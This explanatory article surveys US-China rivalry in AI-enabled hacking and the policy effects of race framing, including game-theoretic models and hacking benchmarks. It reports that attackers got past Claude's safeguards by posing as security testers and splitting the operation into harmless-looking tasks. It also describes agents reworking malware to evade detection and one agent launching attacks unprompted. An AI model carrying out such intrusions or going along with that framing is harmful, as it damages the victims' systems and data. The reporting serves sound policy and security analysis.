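# US-China competition in AI hacking capability and how the idea of a race shapes cybersecurity policy

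## Offensive cyber operations, AI agents and the idea of a race

In an offensive cyber operation, a state breaks into or disrupts someone else's computer systems. The United States and China have run such operations for more than two decades, and both are now using artificial intelligence (AI) in them. Many officials, companies and commentators describe AI development as a race between the two countries that one will win and the other will lose. This idea at first focused on economic growth, military power and scientific standing. Hacking became a large part of it only in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems began to carry out most of the steps in real intrusions.

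### Spying, pre-positioning and sabotage

Espionage copies information and leaves the victim's systems running. A recent Russian campaign was typical in its aims, though not in its methods. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the hackers targeted Ukrainian officials and military drone makers. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two drone parts manufacturers and stole the development kit for a drone's vision system.

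Pre-positioning means gaining hidden access to a rival's infrastructure in peacetime in order to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. In March 2018 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reported that Russian government hackers had entered the networks of American energy companies and collected information on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment. No blackout followed, and the hackers may only have been gathering intelligence. The purpose of an intrusion is often unclear, because spying and preparing sabotage begin with the same steps. A US official quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025) described intruders seeking "long-term access, disruption, and potential sabotage". Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, is the best-known case of pre-positioning, while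 Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone companies, was mainly espionage.

A destructive attack damages data or machinery. Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, made the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Researchers and journalists generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged involvement.

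### How an intrusion works

The stages of a cyber operation are much alike, whatever its purpose. The attackers first find out which of the target's machines face the internet and what software those machines run. Then they get in, often with a stolen password or a deceptive message that persuades an employee to give one up (phishing). The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want, so they move through the network from machine to machine (lateral movement), collecting more passwords and higher privileges. Once they control the systems that matter, they copy data out, hide a way back in or break something.

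The other common way in is through a flaw in the software. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, the code or method that turns it into access or damage. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired. Zero-days are scarce and expensive, so Stuxnet's use of four was one reason analysts suspected that a state had made it.

Most intruders do not need previously unknown flaws, and an AI system can be dangerous without finding any. Software makers publish repairs, called patches, but many organisations take weeks or months to install them, and in the meantime the method of attack may be public. ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that spread in the second half of 2026, depends on this delay. It floods targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered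 Tool Artex*.

### What AI assists and what an agent does alone

A language model by itself only produces text. A hacking agent is a system that plans and carries out an intrusion with little human direction. To build one, someone connects a model to software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, repeating the cycle until the model reaches a goal. The software and the model are separate products. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) explains that ARTEX, a penetration testing framework, contains no model of its own. Its users can plug in American or Chinese models.

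For some years, hackers used AI for individual tasks and connected the steps themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) still described AI's contribution in the last quarter of 2025 as a productivity gain in researching targets, social engineering and writing malware.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets, and Claude then mapped the networks, found flaws, and wrote and tested exploits. In one example this took Claude one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. In a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The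 hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers and splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless individually.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people made the most important decisions: whom to attack, when to move from reconnaissance to intrusion, and what to take. Claude's reports to its operators also contained errors, including passwords that did not work and public information presented as discoveries, so someone had to check them. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as autonomous or as successful as Anthropic reported. Outsiders have had little evidence with which to check Anthropic's account because the company did not name the victims.

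The International AI Safety Report, an international expert review, concluded in February 2026 that AI systems can assist with cyberattacks but still "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of where they were in the sequence and failed to recover from simple mistakes.

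Within months, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made much of that judgement out of date. The institute builds simulated networks and measures how far a model gets by itself. One is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, and another imitates an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the tests, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that each multiplication of the computing budget produced a similar further gain, with no sign of a plateau. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate network in three of ten. These networks were small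 and undefended, and the models already had access when they started, so the tests are good evidence that an agent can move through a network alone but don't show whether it can do so while a competent security team is watching.

Anthropic describes criminals whose agents collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with almost no human work. The Russian group that spied on drone makers had agents check whether security products were detecting its malicious software, and rebuild the software until the products no longer detected it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an operator whose agent picked out vulnerable targets and began attacks unprompted, although its first attempts failed. That agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

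An agent can now survey a target, exploit known flaws, move through a weakly defended network and sort what it steals on its own. It is worse at staying hidden. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes current tools as trading stealth for speed. That suits a thief who needs an hour inside a network, but it is a poor fit for pre-positioning, where access is useful only if it goes unnoticed, perhaps for years.

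The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, said in an alert of 30 November 2026 that agentic AI tools add speed and scale to attacks, but that the techniques and the flaws stay the same, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Scale alone can change who is at risk. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, cited by Help Net Security, argues that skilled attackers used to be too few to bother with minor organisations, but that agents are cheap enough to give everyone that kind of attention.

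### The main actors

US Cyber Command is the military command that attacks foreign networks and defends the Pentagon's own. Since 2018 it has followed a doctrine of persistent engagement, continually disrupting adversaries' hacking at its source. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks for intelligence. The two are headquartered at the same site in Maryland and have long had the same leader. The FBI investigates intrusions at home and takes down the infrastructure that hackers use.

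China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian agency responsible for both foreign espionage and counter-intelligence. Western governments attribute many of the best-known Chinese hacking campaigns to it. The People's Liberation Army has its own hacking units, which it reorganised under a Cyberspace Force in 2024. Both hire private companies, and files leaked from one of them, i-Soon, exposed part of this market in 2024. American agencies also buy from contractors, including old firms such as Booz Allen Hamilton and start-ups such as Twenty.

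AI laboratories are newer to this list, and most did not intend to join it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading American frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. They mostly keep these models on servers they control, so they can watch for misuse and close accounts. The leading Chinese laboratories, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have released many open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it analysed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the reasons were low cost, adequate ability and no visible safeguards once a user describes the work as security testing. The finding partly reflects the models' availability and is weak evidence of who the attackers were.

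American companies also accuse Chinese rivals of improper distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the companies copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

### Where the talk of a race came from

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan for AI. It wrote that "AI has become a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) and set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American readers remembered that date, but the State Council also acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it discussed ageing, medicine and economic growth at length. It justified the plan partly as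 a response to other countries that had already made AI a national strategy.

American strategists soon wrote in the same way about China. By 2018 the magazine *Wired* was carrying an essay on an "AI cold war", whose authors warned against fighting one. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress had set up, told lawmakers that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In July 2025 the Trump administration put the metaphor in the title of its national strategy, *Winning the Race*. (Since September 2026 that administration's official word for AI has been "super intelligence", or SI, which in its usage does not mean AI beyond human ability.)

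The Chinese company DeepSeek made the race feel close in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that came near the best American reasoning models on standard tests and cost far less to use. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, although neither the release nor the reaction to it had anything to do with hacking.

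FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, warned a security conference on 30 October 2025 that AI was shortening the time between intrusion and harm. He singled out Chinese campaigns as a "pacing threat", the Pentagon's term for the rival against which the United States measures itself. Two weeks later Anthropic published its account of the September campaign. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whose comments appear in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), concluded that the long-term danger lay less in the misuse of Western models than in foreign AI industries able to run such campaigns themselves. That forecast may prove right. But the Chinese hackers in the September campaign used an American model, so a longer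 American lead would not have stopped them, though tighter control over who could use the model might have.

The US government's position was not uniform either. According to The Cipher Brief's *2025* (2025), the National Security Strategy of December 2025 played down the security challenge from China and focused on trade and technology. Events in 2026 gave more reason for concern about security. In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and from August intruders were using ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer built, against organisations around the world.

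On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including networks that the FBI and CIA use. The Chinese embassy rejected the accusation and called for new international rules, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that investigators have not established whether the intruders obtained especially sensitive information, and that the FBI's public warning about ARTEX did not link the tool to these breaches or attribute them to China. Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us," a more dismissive response than the language of his own AI strategy would suggest.

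A president can thus treat Chinese hacking as routine while his government treats Chinese AI as a race to be won, and it is not obvious which attitude drives policy. How do people argue from the existence of a rival to a particular budget or programme? How far apart are the two countries' models at hacking, and how much does the gap matter when the tools are free to download? Chinese intrusions would have alarmed Washington without any talk of a race, so which of its decisions on offensive operations, secret software flaws and the spread of hacking tools would it have made anyway? Could either side hold back from building better hacking agents without losing ground, and what, if anything, have the two governments agreed about it?

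## How the race argument gets from a rival to a policy

An American official can accept that China has skilled hackers and strong AI laboratories and still not know what to do about either. The race argument gets from those facts to a policy and rests on four premises: China is trying to win at AI; the American lead is small enough to lose; whichever country leads will be secure, and the other will be at its mercy; and rules and caution take time. Its conclusion is that the United States should speed up and drop whatever slows it down.

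### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Most politicians state only one or two steps of the argument. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic minority leader, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and that European-style rules would only burden American developers. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, came closest to stating the whole argument. While ordering AI into more military systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

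The strongest version of the race argument holds that even a small lead in AI could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its supporters' writings. According to the doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most AI research. Progress will then compound, so the country that gets there first will pull further ahead each month. It will turn that advantage into weapons, including cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and will then be able to stop every other AI programme by threat or force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and author of the widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), thought a lead of a few months could be decisive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a temporary lead could become a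 durable advantage.

Aschenbrenner also responded to people who worry about safety. In a passage that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down to do extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, while a country with a rival close behind would risk losing its lead if it slowed down.

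A milder version of the argument holds only that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) described this as the dominant view in American politics. A congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach human-level AI first, but according to the paper, such ideas had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. The milder version assumes only that being ahead is useful, which few people dispute. But that assumption doesn't justify accepting serious risks to stay ahead. People who argue for accepting those risks have to rely on the dominance doctrine, usually without saying so.

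### Testing the steps

Critics doubt that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This doubt matters less for hacking than for AI in general, because Chinese state hackers were breaking into American networks long before language models could help them. They would want better tools even if nobody in Beijing had ever spoken of a race.

There is good evidence that a lead can be lost. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. As Arbel and Tokson point out, the release alone showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. They also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*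 (2025) that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

But the faster a lead disappears, the harder it is to see how it decides anyone's security, since a country with a four-month lead has only four months to use it. The dominance doctrine avoids this problem only if self-improving AI makes the leader impossible to catch. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents to build AI may already be an early stage of that process. Arbel and Tokson expect it to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they expect a follower to soon enter the same cycle of self-improvement. They concede that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on manufacturing knowledge that is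 hard to write down, whereas hacking depends much more on software, which is easy to copy.

Even a large lead in models would protect a country's networks only indirectly. If an American model finds a flaw first, the software's maker can repair it before a Chinese model finds it, but the repair helps only organisations that install it, and ARTEX works mainly against those that are slow to install repairs. At its most extreme, the dominance doctrine involves disabling a rival's nuclear forces with a cyberattack, but Arbel and Tokson object that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked.

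The critics disagree about whether rules and caution slow AI development. Abiri argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation because companies know what is expected of them, although he acknowledges that much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI. Rendall and colleagues take the opposite view, that building powerful AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. Their worry about a race to the bottom depends on this, because nobody would gain by cutting precautions that took no extra time or effort. It seems more plausible that some precautions cause long delays and others almost none, in which case it makes sense to estimate the delay from each rule separately.

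Companies that use the race argument seldom explain how the rivalry with China justifies a particular policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration on its AI strategy. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Someone who accepts every step so far still has to decide what going faster means. The Biden administration believed in the race and restricted chip sales to China. Officials in the second Trump administration also believed in it, but some, such as the president's then AI adviser David Sacks, concluded that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more of it. Companies disagreed too. Anthropic favoured tight controls, while Nvidia called them misguided and said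 that America wins by sharing. Belief in a race evidently did not settle whether to restrict sales. It is also compatible with a slower, more defensive policy, such as guarding the laboratories' model files properly. Arbel and Tokson say that security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop a capable state, and that pressure to hurry makes this worse. If they are right, hurrying could shorten America's lead.

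### The security dilemma in hacking

The race argument also assumes that the rival's behaviour does not depend on one's own. International relations scholars have long doubted this. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both end up worse off. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor can create such a dilemma where none existed, because each country sees the other's investment as proof that they are racing.

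The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which one a state is preparing for. Hidden access to a foreign network can serve either purpose. The best way to learn what a rival's hackers are planning is to break into the machines they work from, and an agency that does so for early warning has the same access as one that means to wipe those machines. Officials who discover the intrusion cannot tell its purpose from the code, and that purpose may change overnight. Ben Buchanan made this argument at length in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). He later worked in the Biden White House and, according to Transformer, was among the officials behind the chip controls.

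Time and secrecy make matters worse. Access to a well-defended network can take months to gain, so both states have to start in peacetime if they want the option of using it in a crisis. Neither can reassure the other by revealing how little access it has, because it would lose that access once the victim knew about it. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides could expect to win.

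AI agents blur the line further, since an agent that finds flaws to repair them also finds flaws that someone could exploit. They might help in one respect, because a state that could break in within hours would have less reason to maintain access to its rival's power grid for years. The British tests used undefended networks, so they do not show that anyone can yet break in that quickly against a watchful target.

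The security dilemma is a limited explanation because it describes states that mainly want to be safe and misread each other. A government that steals aircraft designs, or plans to cut off ports during a war over Taiwan, has not been misunderstood, and its rival's restraint will not necessarily change its plans. The dilemma is much better at explaining why both countries keep seeking access to each other's critical networks than at explaining espionage for profit.

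### A race in three symbols

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used game theory to model the fear of corner-cutting. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

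Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let one be ahead by D. The leader picks a safety level s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and leaves the follower with 1 − e, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

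s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to s = D/e without causing the follower to gamble. The leader has no reason to take fewer, because that would only add risk. When D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − D/e.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
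| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

In the first row, the follower could overtake the leader only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it stays behind. Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 80 to 60 percent. Lowering enmity to 0.4 without changing the lead cuts it to 50 percent, and doing both cuts it to zero. Nobody knows how to measure D or e for two real countries, so these numbers are not forecasts.

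People on both sides of the argument can use this result. Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead amounts to a case for a larger D. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects. The risk depends on the ratio of D to enmity, so a policy that doubled both the American lead and the hostility between the countries would leave the risk unchanged. It is at least possible that chip controls have worked this way.

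Race framing affects the model through e, the enmity term. The phrase "better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues cite from a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, implies an e of 1 or above. Vice President JD Vance came close to that view when he warned that an American pause could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." If such talk raised enmity from 0.4 to 1 and the lead stayed at 0.2, the risk would rise from 50 to 80 percent without any change in the technology.

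In the model, giving teams more information can also raise the risk. When two teams at full enmity have capabilities drawn at random from the same range as safety levels, the risk is 50 percent if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 percent. The risk rises because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. By this reasoning, publishing exactly how close the two countries are might do some harm, although it also lets people correct exaggerated fears.

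### Why hacking fits the model badly

The model ends when somebody wins, but nobody wins at hacking. Both countries use their tools every day, and a lead this month affects what each can steal or repair this month. The model also fixes capability from the start, whereas a real follower can copy the leader's methods or download an open-weight model, so the leader's own work reduces D. Hacking also involves many more than two players, including Russia, North Korea, criminal groups and the security companies that defend against them.

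Disaster also differs between hacking and the model, where it strikes everyone equally and comes only from the winner's AI. The nearest equivalent in hacking is a tool that escapes its user's control. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Russia did not have to be ahead of anyone to cause that damage. When every player's tools are in use at once, carelessness is as dangerous in a follower as in the leader.

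People who fall behind in a race seem to become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. They took more risks when they were behind and fewer when they were ahead, and they were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had. The state of the race affected their choices more than their appetite for risk did. The finding about leaders supports Aschenbrenner, but in a contest between two countries, one country's lead puts the other behind, so a policy of staying ahead would make the rival more reckless if governments behave like the participants. The pattern came from exploratory analysis, however, and applying it to governments is a big assumption because ministries have lawyers, budgets and institutional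 memories that the volunteers lacked.

Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model that complicates the advice further. The model combines an arms race with a patent race. Spending on safety can raise the overall risk in this model, because teams that feel safer deploy immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, as in the 2013 model.

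### The critics of the framing and their opponents

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early in separating the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. Either might lead people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions for global leadership.

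Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). But he also considers it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading country consolidate its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori et al.). He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree more about whether China is pursuing a decisive lead than about whether one is possible.

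Without judging whether the race is real, Abiri argues that dropping safety rules would not deliver the security its advocates promise, partly because cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation are the most immediate dangers and only regulation can suppress them. That reasoning is less convincing for state hacking than for disinformation. The safeguards he names include disclosure requirements and legal liability, and neither would do much to restrain a Chinese intelligence officer running an open-weight model on his own servers.

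Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the AI. Hacking is relevant to the second danger, through possible attacks on nuclear command systems. Most of their argument concerns AI much more powerful than a hacker would need to steal from a telephone company.

Scholars often criticise the phrase "arms race" because AI is useful in medicine and commerce as well as war. *Mainframes*, a study of rhetoric by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this objection and finds that the phrase hides which uses of AI deserve priority. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but accept that it could include one in military applications. Hacking for the state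 is one of those applications, so the objection is weakest there.

Other critics argue that the race story may come true because people act on it. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises essays from the University of Cambridge that attribute the framing's power more to this possibility than to its accuracy. An anecdote in Transformer shows how this could happen. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of the new American strategy, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. A single remark is thin evidence, though this one does come from the Chinese side.

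These critics are less independent of one another than they may appear from the number of titles. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2025 paper and co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for their account of the narrative.

Supporters of the race view made much of their case before these critiques appeared, but parts of it serve as replies. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AI and mobilise, and on that view Beijing's present lack of interest is not reassuring. The political scientist Graham Allison, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expects the fiercest rivalry in history and thinks the United States can win it. Supporters could also fairly say that a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American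 intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a huge secret AI project and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up, and one official decided this was a sales pitch. That is a reason to distrust Altman's evidence, but Chinese capability has to be judged on other grounds.

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would give the US time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this holds only if China does not attack first and if Washington actually uses its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. A change of government could resolve the objection about safety but not the one about a Chinese attack, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over the other's software.

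On hacking, the critics' stronger arguments are against the inference that faster development will make American networks safer. They have not shown that the rivalry itself is imaginary, and most don't try to.

### Does the framing change minds?

Americans seem to care about the contest, but how much depends on what they are asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI rated leadership higher but were no more worried about China leading, and RAND infers that the worry comes from broader attitudes to China. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called it important to be the leader. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It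 Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in an April 2026 survey, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China.

The largest shift in opinion comes from a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, which Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes. In the poll, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was developing them. This shows that a rival's actions affect support, but not that the race metaphor does, because the second question gave people a new fact about the world rather than a new description of the same facts.

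*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, comes closer to testing the message itself. The experiment randomly assigned Americans to read different short articles. One urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Two others warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on the common good of humanity. The call to stay ahead changed little. The Musk article cut agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 percent, while the Hawking article had no clear effect. It is odd that two such similar warnings had such different effects, and the result would be more convincing if another study had replicated it.

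The experiment also could not measure the effect of the idea of a race itself, because every participant, including those who read no article, first learned that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It could measure only what further messages added. Many respondents also saw no conflict between arming and cooperating, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other.

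Public opinion may have little influence here, since few voters follow decisions about software flaws or Cyber Command's budget. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which stories about AI raised American state legislators' engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. The study gives no reason to think that stories about competition get more attention than other stories, and legislators who pay attention to a bill may not vote for it. Still, people who work on China policy in Washington tend to believe that stories about competition have a strong effect. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it is an open secret that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is a way to get it done.

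### Three tests of whether the framing caused a policy

Surveys cannot show why a government adopted a particular programme. To find out, researchers can check whether policymakers cited the rival, whether the policy followed news about the rival, and whether another explanation fits equally well.

Supporters of a policy can easily cite China, so their doing so is the weakest evidence that the race shaped the policy. If a policy's makers never mention China, even in private, the race probably had little influence on it. But when OpenAI cites China in support of its views on copyright, we can infer only that the company expected the argument to persuade.

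The timing of a policy is better evidence of its cause than an official's later explanation. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer reports that David Sacks later said R1 had proved Trump right. The release cannot have been the reason, since the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024. A general belief in the race may still have contributed, but ordinary Republican dislike of regulation would probably have been enough on its own.

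The kind of news that precedes a cybersecurity policy also helps show whether the idea of a race explains it. A strong new Chinese model is news about a race, while a Chinese break-in is news only about the rival. If Congress funds better defences for telephone companies after Chinese spies are found in their networks, the intrusion is enough to explain the decision. The race framing is a better explanation if Congress funds AI hacking agents in the months after a Chinese laboratory catches up on a benchmark and no new intrusion has come to light.

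Looking for another explanation means asking what would have happened without the idea of a race, with everything else the same. Criminals and Russian spies also use hacking agents, so a rule that protects against all of them can be justified without a Chinese rival. The 2022 chip controls are harder to explain without China, since China was their target. But an official could want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons without believing that AI development has a winner. In such cases, the idea of a race may have affected the size or urgency of a policy more than whether it existed.

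## How far apart American and Chinese models are at hacking

Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese AI trails American AI range from about three months to more than a year. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different skills. A model may recognise a flaw in a program but be unable to exploit it, or write a good exploit but fail to navigate a network of twenty machines. The gap between American and Chinese models can therefore vary widely from test to test, and on some there may be none.

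### What the tests measure

CyberGym, the best-known test of how well models find flaws, uses 1,507 old flaws in real software. The model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the same input doesn't crash the repaired version, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

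Someone hunting for a zero-day has no such description to start from. Crashing a program also falls far short of breaking into a system. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the paper behind CyberGym reported 759 raw crashes, and manual checks confirmed only nine as zero-days. The test also barely distinguishes the best models now. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to work from, and suspects that the top scores are already close to the maximum.

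ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests the next stage. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and earns credit for each of 16 steps towards running arbitrary code on the machine. A model can score 30 percent without producing an exploit that would give an attacker control. ExploitGym gives no partial credit on its 898 flaws, but its conditions are easier because the software's standard protections are off. In both tests somebody else has already found the flaw, and the model doesn't have to get its exploit onto a victim's computer.

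The usual test of whole intrusions is AISI's The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no defenders, its designers built in a route to the end, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Irregular, an AI security company, runs a similar test, CyScenarioBench, with scenarios based on real incidents.

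### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

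The jump was in building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that they had been most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

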